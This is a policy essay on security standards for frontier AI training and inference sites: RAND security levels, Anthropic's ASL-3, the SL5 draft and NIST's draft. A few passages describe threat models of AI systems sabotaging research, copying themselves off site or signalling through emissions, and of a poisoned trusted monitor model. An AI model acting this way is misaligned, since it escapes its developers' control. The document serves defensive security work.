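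RAND does not appear to have published its SL3 draft, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixes problems such as the output quota, or who would inspect a site. Oddly, the draft for the much harder SL5 is public. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) released it in May as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Until RAND publishes its own draft, an architect who wants to build to SL3 has only the 2024 benchmark.

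### Anthropic's ASL-3

Anthropic has published a detailed claim of protection at roughly this level. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes one standard against misuse of a model and another against theft of its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic activated both in May 2025 for its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule that out.

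The security standard covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. The stated reason is that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm these attackers can already do.

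ASL-3 is weakest in its treatment of insiders. It covers "basic" insiders, who don't have access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) dates this wording to 14 May 2025, eight days before the company launched Opus 4. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

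Anthropic calls the change minor, but it matters a lot to anyone comparing ASL-3 with SL3, because meeting ASL-3 requires less despite the shared number. A disgruntled researcher with access to the weights is the kind of insider RAND put in OC3. The Foundation for American Innovation also counts sophisticated insiders among the threats to sites that train frontier models.

Some of Anthropic's controls should still hinder these insiders. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Anthropic has also begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them over time until undetected theft became very difficult.

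The company said it had added more than 100 controls in all, and that 5.2% of its staff worked on security, just above the minimum share in RAND's SL3. It was also still reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which a certifier would want to see first.

Anthropic itself decides whether it meets ASL-3. Outside auditors have certified the company against general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management. Third parties also audited an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Hired testers simulate attacks. This is useful evidence, but none of it is a formal finding by an outside body that the listed attackers would fail.

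ASL-3 came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary and rewrote in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. A clarification in April 2026 says only that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

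Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports, while the safety levels appear in an appendix of notes. ASL-3 is still in use, though, and an early 2026 risk report from Anthropic has a section on weight security among its protections for ASL-3 models.

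Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This moves Anthropic some way from fixed tiers towards individual review. A reviewer can criticise the company's reasoning in more detail than a pass mark would allow, but customers can no longer learn as much from the level's name.

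### The security goal in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model, including its weights, and its physical infrastructure. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

The code nearly adopted RAND's scale. The AI evaluation organisation METR based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, mainly on the code's third draft, and the template sets SL3 as the minimum security goal. Under the final code of July 2025, each company instead writes its own security goal, naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Models less capable than one already free to download are exempt, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

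An appendix lists measures similar to RAND's, such as a register of every place the weights are stored, interfaces that resist copying, and background checks. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The European Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of a reviewer hired by the company.

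The Commission has to judge each company's goal individually, so two companies could both comply while preparing for different attackers. A fixed minimum of SL3 would have avoided this, but it would also have tied a legal duty to a list that RAND never meant as a compliance regime. The duty falls on the company that provides the model, so a data centre doesn't receive a certificate it could show to its next tenant.

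### The Binance theft as a test

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. A state-backed group used methods that people usually associate with criminals.

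The theft is hard to place on RAND's scale. Months of preparation and tricks played on staff fit OC3, but protection from prosecution by the attackers' own government is a feature of OC4. RAND grades the operation rather than its sponsor, so an assessor who knew the team's size and budget could place it. ASL-3 is less helpful because it excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, even those that use only what a criminal gang could.

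In a sham interview, an attacker may pose as a recruiter to trick an employee, which is social engineering, or apply for a job in order to spy, which is placing an agent. RAND scores the first at 5 for OC3 and the second at only 1. The Binance interviews sound more like the first. Background checks on new staff would not stop a fake recruiter, because the victim already works for the company, but limited access and two-person approval might.

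Binance's hijacked AI tool is a bigger problem for SL3. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. RAND's 2024 insider measures, such as background checks and training, make no sense for software.

AI companies already give AI tools some responsibility. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. An attacker who hijacked such a reviewer could more easily get a harmful change through. An SL3 standard written today should probably bar AI agents from counting as one of the two people who approve access to the weights.

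How much attackers will spend also depends on the value of what they could steal. Binance lost 6,300 times the largest OC3 budget of $1 million, so a gang hoping for that much money has good reason to spend more than that budget. A frontier model is also worth far more than $1 million, although a thief would have to find a buyer or enough computing power to run it.

A training site is easier to defend than a cryptocurrency exchange in one respect, because the weights run to terabytes, whereas thieves can move cryptocurrency with a short signed message. Attackers who got into an SL3 site as the Binance thieves did would still have to get all that data past the monitoring and output limits.

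### When attacks get cheaper

An SL3 certificate gives less assurance each year if AI keeps making OC3 attackers more capable, and there is good evidence from 2026 that it does. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It described a hacktivist using stolen access keys, several individuals seeking money, and a state spy, each of whom ran a sustained campaign against multiple victims. A year earlier, each campaign would have needed many skilled people. Anthropic sees such misuse directly, but only the cases it catches, and attacking many ordinary victims is much easier than attacking one site with SL3 defences.

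Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but showed no clear practical gain in discovering them.

When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, so they only have to build the exploit. SL3 gives a company up to seven days to install critical updates on production systems. If a model can help an attacker build a working exploit in one day, the site could be exposed for up to six more days. The patch deadline therefore looks like the most outdated part of SL3.

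Easier discovery of flaws would do more damage, because the line between SL3 and SL4 depends on the assumption that gangs don't have many zero-days. In *Security*, Thiergart mentioned that someone had already used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. That was in May 2025. One zero-day is far from a large stock, but it suggests the assumption needs regular checking.

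If AI let many more groups build new attacks cheaply, it would also undermine ASL-3's exclusions. The figure of about ten highly capable non-state groups would be far too low. The reason for excluding such groups would also fail, because a stolen model may add little to what a state can already do but could add a great deal to a small gang that became dangerous only with the help of AI.

The usual reply is that experts can rescore the tiers. RAND expected its benchmarks to need corrections, and its scoring rule makes part of the update simple, because the defences against an attack move into SL3 once that attack scores above 1 for OC3. AI could plausibly raise the OC3 score for placing an agent as a job candidate, by helping to fake an applicant's identity and work, but it is unlikely to give a gang the power to carry out a military takeover.

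Rescoring is necessary, but it may be too slow. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights came out 14 months after its experts met in May 2025, twice as long as the lead that Epoch found for Mythos. Changes to a site also take time. An operator can shorten a patch deadline in a week, but giving every copy of the weights separate storage may mean rebuilding part of the data centre. Meanwhile, the certifier would have to either leave an outdated certificate in place or withdraw it from an operator that had followed every rule.

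A better certificate might describe what the attacker already has instead of what the attacker can spend. RAND says defenders at SL3 must assume attackers with unexpected access or capabilities, such as an insider's access or a zero-day. A site could therefore be certified to withstand someone with one employee's credentials and one zero-day. AI would increase the number of people who fit that description, but it would not by itself make the certificate false. A government could publish an estimate of how many such attackers exist and update it without reinspecting every site.

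## Guarding a training site against state-level attackers

A leading state that makes one AI company a top priority (OC5) can probably recruit some of the company's employees and break through much of its software. Defences at the top level, SL5, must therefore protect the weights even after other defences have failed. The most detailed public attempt to specify SL5 defences is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026. They updated it on 4 June, when it was still preliminary and had 43 controls in ten families.

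The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose members include security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, with a note that a listing doesn't imply endorsement. The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of choosing to. It doesn't expect them to work at that level today. Buildings, chips and vetted staff take years to prepare, so version 0.1 covers only those. Later versions will add the rest, building on the controls that the US Defense Department uses for cloud services holding secret information.

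The draft assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Its main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Nobody could sell access over the internet to a model guarded in this way, but a model at that stage may be worth more inside the company than as a product.

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research, software, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the text it produces (which an attacker could use to train an imitation), as well as the weights. They also worry about AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves off the site. Version 0.1 has no controls specifically for such models, but many of the defences against spies would also hinder them.

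### A network inside a network

The outer SL5 Network holds everything the company uses to develop and run its most sensitive models, and has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centres and an office in San Francisco, as long as each site meets all the SL5 requirements. Allowing city offices is a concession to the staff. In *Security*, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get all the frontier engineers to move to the desert.

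The weight enclaves are inside this network, and only machines in them can access the weights directly. Training and research on a model's internals happen there. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code in it interactively. This is a big loss for researchers who are used to trying an idea, looking at the result and changing a line of code. The outer network is less strict, and AI models may write and run experiments there without full human review, on confined machines with few privileges.

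Thiergart and colleagues use the term "air-gapped" loosely for the enclaves, each of which has a narrow link to the outer network. Without this link, nobody could use the model. Hardware on the link limits how fast data can leave. This limit is probably the most important control in the draft, since it still works if the attackers have evaded all the monitoring.

### Rooms and people

All SL5 machines, and all the desks from which people use them, are in "red zones". The company builds these to the rules for US government secure rooms, but its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits them. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles sound. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power conditioning stops spies from learning anything from fluctuations in the supply. Wireless devices are forbidden.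 Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or 15 if the secrets are in approved locked containers. A running cluster can't be locked in a container, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies.

Racks in the enclaves need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. At 72 accelerators per rack, as at Microsoft's Fairwater campus, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 1,400 shielded racks. The shielding is partly meant to contain the model, since an advanced model might send out messages by varying the machines' emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified sites, current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against such emissions, so few commercial builders are likely to have experience with it. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether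 an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks.

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone unescorted, and one of them must continuously escort anyone else who enters, including a technician from the chip supplier. Hardware fails so often at this scale that escorting repair crews could take up much of the highest-level staff's time. At least two authorised people must be in a red zone at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval.

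Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough, and their draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5 without government help. Under the draft, every employee fills in a form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. But it can use only records that a private firm may lawfully see, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors staff. The drafters also don't yet know how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard. This gap is serious because Thiergart described the share of technical staff who aren't US citizens as extremely high.

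Two-person control is supposed to make up for some of this, but how much it helps depends on how long the attacker can wait. Suppose a state has recruited two of a site's 20 most trusted employees, and the site draws two of the 20 at random for each day's shift. The chance of drawing both recruits is only 1 in 190, but they would still share a shift about twice a year. They would then have to copy the weights and get them out of the building, which is hard, but they could wait years for a good opportunity.

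### Chips, suppliers and training data

The draft is furthest from current products in what it asks of AI chips. Under its controls, an accelerator has to protect the weights even if the attacker controls the server around it, which means that it must:

- prove its identity, and that it started up with approved firmware, using a key built in at the factory
- block the server from reading the parts of its memory that hold sensitive data
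- encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators
- resist physical tampering
- run only signed code

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement, so a site built with them would fail the draft as written. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor instead of the accelerator itself, and commercial chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Chip designs are finalised years before the chips reach a data centre, and designers have to include the required features by then. The drafters aren't sure that suitable chips will arrive in time.

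Even when a chip runs only signed code, an attacker may be able to combine approved operations that are harmless individually into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. In a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, even in combination. Nobody has yet established that either is practical for training.

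The supply-chain controls are more familiar. The company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them continuously and makes them pass the requirements on to their subcontractors. It inspects critical parts, for example with X-rays, and tests a sample of the accelerator chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works well for finding a flaw that every chip shares, but it can easily miss a few altered chips. If a state had tampered with 10 chips out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

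The draft treats training data as another supply that an attacker could tamper with. New data stays in a physically separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, and people review what the software flags. But according to the draft, the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

This leaves SL5 weaker against sabotage than against theft. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the results of experiments can be small, but training needs a lot of outside data. A site can therefore restrict outgoing traffic far more tightly than incoming traffic. In the essay's example, a company uses a trusted AI model to monitor a more capable one. An attacker who planted a hidden flaw in the trusted model's training data could cause a catastrophe without stealing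 anything.

### How slow the link must be

The outbound limit rests on a simple fact. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. (This holds for everything that leaves, so a disk in somebody's pocket counts too. The hardware limit covers only the network.)

Copying two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The table also shows how many people could read text continuously over the same link, assuming 250 words a minute and no compression.

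| Outbound limit (megabits per second) | Time to copy 2 terabytes | People who could read continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 hours | 500,000 |
| 10 | 18.5 days | 50,000 |
| 1 | 185 days | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 500 |

With a limit of 100 megabits per second, a thief who gets in on a Friday evening could copy the weights by Monday. At 1 megabit per second, the defenders have half a year to notice. That is probably enough if the monitoring works, but the limit is supposed to protect the weights even if the monitoring fails, and an OC5 operation can last for years. Only the limit in the bottom row comes close to stopping such an attacker by itself.

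Even 0.1 megabits per second is plenty for human readers, but AI agents write much faster than people read. If each agent produces 400 characters a second, a link of 1 megabit per second can carry the full output of about 300 agents, and a link of 0.1 megabits per second about 30. A company that had automated its research might want many thousands of agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the models' written reasoning before their answers leave the enclave, sending only summaries of results, or having the most capable model write plans that weaker models outside carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having a weaker model write the full text while the strongest model only answers its short questions. It also notes that text compresses much better than weights do, so a site can tighten its limit without losing as much useful output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect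 Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes also requiring every message that leaves a server to match an incoming request.

Thieves can compress a model's weights before sending them out (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026), so a site should base its limit on outgoing data on the smallest copy worth stealing. The limit should also apply to all the site's enclaves combined. If the same model sits in four enclaves, a thief could take a quarter of it from each and finish in a quarter of the time.

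Version 0.1 gives no figure for the limit. Each organisation sets its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so two sites could both claim SL5 even if an attacker could copy one's weights in a week and would need a decade to copy the other's. A published tier would need a common requirement, but a single speed for all sites wouldn't work. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a 0.1-megabit-per-second link takes five years, but copying a 200-gigabyte model takes only six months, and the operator of a site certified in advance doesn't yet know which model it will train. It would be better to fix a minimum copying time, such as five years, and have an assessor recheck the speed before each training run.

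### Training across several sites

The limit conflicts with the usual method of training one model at several sites, because any link fast enough for that method is also fast enough to steal the weights. The sites work on different batches of data and regularly pool the changes that each has calculated for the weights. These changes, called gradients, are roughly as large as the model. Moving 2 terabytes every minute requires about 267 gigabits per second, which is 267,000 times the limit of 1 megabit per second. Even if engineers reduced the traffic a thousandfold, it would still be 267 times the limit.

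The draft confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers above the limit must go on encrypted disks. Microsoft's linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin would count as two enclaves, and couriers would carry the disks between them.

A courier delivering 2 terabytes a day moves an average of 185 megabits per second, but the sites can combine their work only once a day instead of every minute or so. Thiergart and colleagues give reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it did, as a speculative example of training that might tolerate this delay. Each site could practise separately and exchange gradients daily. They accept that training over several sites may turn out to be infeasible. Couriers also give attackers a new target, because one disk holds as much data as a 1-megabit-per-second link could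 carry out of a site in six months.

If the rule stands, a company's largest SL5 training run can be no bigger than its largest site can support. That would hurt a company that has spread its chips over many sites, and give it a reason to put off SL5 for as long as its competitors do. The limit also depends on what counts as one site. The draft seems to allow a single enclave to span a campus like Fairwater, which has three buildings, though this isn't explicit. It requires alarmed, hardened conduits for enclave traffic between buildings.

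### Links that depend on encryption

The outer SL5 Network may still use long-distance connections, for example between a data centre and an office. Each connection needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even this would keep out a state, and ask for evidence either way. They think equipment certified to a higher standard by the National Security Agency, which government contractors can get, may be preferable.

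Their doubt looks more justified since 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, not in a particular product. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

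Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses would help anyone read traffic between two SL5 sites. It does point to a gap in the two-supplier rule, though. Buying from different suppliers protects against one manufacturer's mistakes, but version 0.1 doesn't require the two devices to use different algorithms. If both use the same one, a flaw in its mathematics defeats both. The next version could fix this by requiring post-quantum encryption in at least one of the devices.

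Other parts of the draft also depend on cryptography, including signed code, encrypted disks and the chips' proofs of identity. The outbound limit would slow a thief just as much even if every cipher in the building had failed, which is a good reason to set it strictly.

### Buildings that only run models

The SL5 draft starts with a general-purpose cluster and adds controls. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead proposes limiting a site to inference, which means running finished models rather than training them.

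RAND's design divides the system into strictly separate parts. Data diodes, devices that physically restrict data to flowing in one direction, control movement between them. Engineers use formal methods (mathematical proof) to check the rules for passing messages between parts. The software is fixed, and network connections and physical access are very limited. RAND accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for most uses, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

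*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide deck by Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026), shows how engineers can arrive at a design of this kind. Comer and Young used a method from safety engineering that begins with the losses to prevent rather than a list of threats. They listed every step a data centre performs, cut the steps and features it could do without, worked out what the remaining parts must never do, and repeated the process. The result was a custom-built site with no networking, few people, restricted physical deliveries and only intermittent availability. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". This directly challenges the SL5 draft, although the draft's enclaves apply some of the same thinking by allowing only the minimum software.

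RAND says that such a site can be built today with proven technologies. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but that judgement was largely about models connected to the internet, and the new design gives up ordinary connections. The claim that the site can be built today rests on a design, not a working site, and RAND recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping.

Training is much harder to narrow in this way. The weights change constantly during training, and engineers change the code when a run goes wrong, whereas a finished model's weights are fixed, so the software around them can be too. Training also needs enormous amounts of data, any of which an attacker may have poisoned, while inference needs only questions from outside. A site for emergency planners can be offline for part of the day, but idle time on a frontier cluster is very expensive. The Foundation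 for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing complicates any decision to shut down part of a cluster after a suspected break-in. It also warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not keep up with the amount of data moving through a cluster.

Frequent hardware failures also make it difficult to keep people out. In *Security*, Thiergart listed a radically simpler set of training software and hardware as an open research problem, and asked whether inference could continue at all at SL5. RAND now has a plausible answer to the question about inference, at least in theory, but there doesn't seem to be one yet for simplifying training systems.

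The two designs could work together. A company might train a model in an SL5 enclave, then carry the finished weights on an encrypted disk to an inference site. A certificate for the inference site would not show whether someone had already copied or corrupted the model in the enclave.

### Is SL5 attainable?

Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their view is strongest for weights in daily use, which have to be readable somewhere and are held on thousands of machines that people must repair and reprogram. Defenders have to succeed every day for years against techniques that may never have become public, and even perfectly enforced rules won't help against a technique they don't cover.

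Sceptics also doubt that any company would do what SL5 requires. They expect that a company asked for complete isolation would adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. An enclave described as "air-gapped" despite having a network link is arguably a small example.

One reply is that SL5 is a less demanding standard than the sceptics assume. Under RAND's definition, a site need only plausibly claim that it can stop most top-priority operations. More precisely, the goal might be an 80–90% chance that such an operation fails to steal the weights within two years, by which time the model is usually far behind the best. This target is much easier to meet than keeping the weights secret forever, though nobody has shown that SL5 would meet it.

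The outbound limit also answers the point about daily use reasonably well, because people can use the weights every day without the weights leaving the enclave. It doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's techniques. But a thief could still carry a disk out of the building or tamper with the hardware that enforces the limit. I expect a well-funded state would put most of its effort into these physical attacks.

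Security measures are useful even if they can't stop every attacker. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that every attacker a company shuts out reduces the number of groups that could end up with the model. A leading state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists, whereas a criminal gang might sell it to anyone. Similarly, Thiergart argued in *Security* that defenders can at least make an attack much more expensive.

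Some recent evidence suggests that companies might accept isolation. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that the company had made this change after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents containing models during research as one of several layers of protection. The change is meant to contain the models rather than to stop spies, and a cluster without live internet access can still have other connections that an air gap would rule out. Even so, a leading company has given up a convenience that sceptics might have expected it to keep.

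The full set of SL5 measures would disrupt research much more. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts long waits for approval, fewer kinds of experiment and less discussion between teams. It expects safety research to suffer more than other work, because much safety research needs wide access to the newest models. Replacing public software with in-house tools could even introduce new flaws, since fewer people will have used the tools and found the bugs. The essay still concludes that the added security is worth these drawbacks.

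Timing may be the bigger obstacle. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come after AI has begun to automate AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, which is also the earliest the Task Force hopes to have SL5 ready. IAPS likewise judges that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced states. A company that orders ordinary chips and puts up an ordinary building this year can't easily upgrade them to SL5 in 2028.

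An SL5 certificate could state the results of tests on individual defences, such as whether a chip rejects unsigned code, and the minimum time needed to copy the weights over the network. The claim that a billion-dollar operation would fail is a judgement, and the certificate should label it as one and name whoever made it.

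## The American standard for AI data centres now in draft

The US government's own work on a standard began with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Its section "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage" (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST jointly develop new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. According to the plan, AI is expected to work with some of the government's most sensitive data, and the sites where these models run should resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly RAND's OC5.

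The plan is not formally binding, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, so no agency has to act on it. NIST did so on 27 July 2026, when it released the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239. It took public comments until 25 September.

The plan is about sites where military and intelligence agencies use finished models, while Guo and Tomlinson's draft also covers training, at sites that may serve many customers. The wider scope is sensible, because a spy who copies a model where it was trained has no need to break into the military site that uses it. However, NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems, including those at the plan's sites, unless the officials responsible for those systems approve.

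### Four zones

Guo and Tomlinson start from high-performance computers, the large machines that scientists use for simulations. NIST published a threat analysis of these machines in 2024 and, in 2026, a security overlay, which is a set of controls adapted for them. The new draft is a similar threat analysis for AI and keeps the same four zones.

| Zone | What happens there | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
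| **Computing** | Machines train and run models | Far more accelerators, on networks that make them work as one system |
| **Data storage** | Disks hold training data, checkpoints and finished models | Huge amounts of raw video, audio and documents, often from outside sources |
| **Access** | Users log in; data enters and leaves | A gateway that takes requests for the model and returns its answers |
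| **Management** | Administrators configure and watch the machines | Much more monitoring, logging and checking of compliance |

The access zone changes the most. Several attacks in the draft come through its gateway, including distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains an imitation on them. A site that only trains models has no public gateway, so most of the advice on these attacks doesn't apply to it. A future standard could handle such differences by setting requirements for each zone and dropping the gateway requirements for sites that don't have a gateway.

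Guo and Tomlinson also mention that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves. The SL5 draft relies heavily on such a limit, but Guo and Tomlinson give it one sentence and no figure.

### Firmware, shared chips, long cables and insiders

One example in the draft concerns the firmware (software built into a machine's components) that starts a server before its operating system loads. An attacker who rents a whole server, or takes over its baseboard management controller, may be able to plant malicious code in a chip on the motherboard, where it survives a factory reset. The next customer to rent the server could then get the malicious code with it. Guo and Tomlinson's main remedy is a hardware root of trust, a component that attackers can't alter and that checks the firmware before it runs.

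Shared chips create a different problem. If an accelerator's memory isn't properly cleared after a job, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Researchers have also shown that a "Rowhammer" attack, which accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, works on graphics chips and can badly reduce a model's accuracy. Both attacks require running a program on the victim's hardware. That is easy at a site that rents out its chips and much harder at one where a single company uses every machine, so a certificate should state whether the site has more than one tenant.

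The draft's example of a link between sites is Microsoft's connection between Wisconsin and Atlanta. An attacker could tap such a link to copy the traffic, or impersonate each site to the other and alter it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that joining sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, though they also say Microsoft uses dedicated cables. Their solutions chapter contains nothing specific to these links. The far stricter SL5 draft forbids them between enclaves.

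An insider, such as an administrator who can already read checkpoints, could copy one. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", under which the system continuously checks every user, device and program, even inside the network. This works well against a thief with a stolen password but much less well against the real administrator, because the system would confirm that the person has permission and allow the copy. The draft also recommends human approval for critical actions, but its example is someone releasing the wrong model by accident. RAND's SL3 benchmark is stricter, requiring several people to approve each new full copy of the weights.

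### Why no site could pass it yet

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the rest of the site to separate work. As a result, they cover only part of the defence against some of the threats they address. Background checks, a main defence against insiders, fall under personnel. A foreign service that tampers with a server before delivery is a firmware threat, but inspecting the supplier falls under the supply chain.

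The draft has no attacker tiers either. It mentions industrial spies and state-sponsored attackers but doesn't match measures to them, so an operator can't tell which measures would stop a gang or a state. It also sets no pass mark and creates no certificate. An assessor couldn't use its advice that a gateway should be "rigorously monitored and secured" to fail a site, because almost any operator could claim to follow it.

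None of this is really a fault, since the draft is an analysis meant to prepare for guidelines. It is still rough in places. For example, Guo and Tomlinson write that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen "by more than 1,000" since 2018, without giving a unit. The delay is a bigger worry, because NIST took about two years to get from its analysis of scientific machines to the overlay. At the same pace, an overlay for AI sites would arrive around the middle of 2028, although NIST can reuse much of the earlier work and may be faster.

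While the American standard is still in draft, ETSI, a European standards body, has already published TS 104 033, a specification with security requirements for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it covers the components, interfaces and services that protect models, datasets and training. This slightly qualifies Guo and Tomlinson's complaint about missing standards, but the specification is for the computing platform, so it doesn't settle how to certify a whole site.

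### The framework for the whole site

The separate work may be combined into a wider framework. NIST's agenda for the July workshop lists a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" by Tomlinson, who is part of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST doesn't appear to have published the slides or a text, so it is unknown whether the framework will have tiers.

The evidence is mixed on whether the standard will grade sites by attacker or by harm. The talk shared a session with those on SL3 and SL5, whose levels depend on the attacker, and the Action Plan also describes the attacker a site must resist. But NIST usually grades by harm. Its general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, comes with low, moderate and high baselines, and an organisation picks one according to the damage a breach would do. A framework built on those baselines would be easier to write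 and would fit the rest of the government's rules, but buyers couldn't use it to tell which attackers a site could stop.

NIST has begun to gather material on what the draft leaves out. The workshop had separate discussion groups on facilities and on the supply chain, and the Defense Department's supercomputing programme co-organised it, according to the NIST event page.

CAISI has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing AI systems. That description does not include inspecting buildings, so another body would probably have to issue any certificates.

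In early December 2026, NIST's recent AI news included a draft on evaluating models, open for comment until February 2027, and a document on responding to incidents during training and testing, but no data centre framework. The list is short, so this is only weak evidence that the framework is not about to appear.

### Adapting the standards that exist

NIST wouldn't have to write everything from scratch. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site where a single company owns everything and trains frontier models. The standards included SP 800-53, the international standard ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a common audit for service companies. The foundation found that they work well for the environments they were written for, which don't include training clusters.

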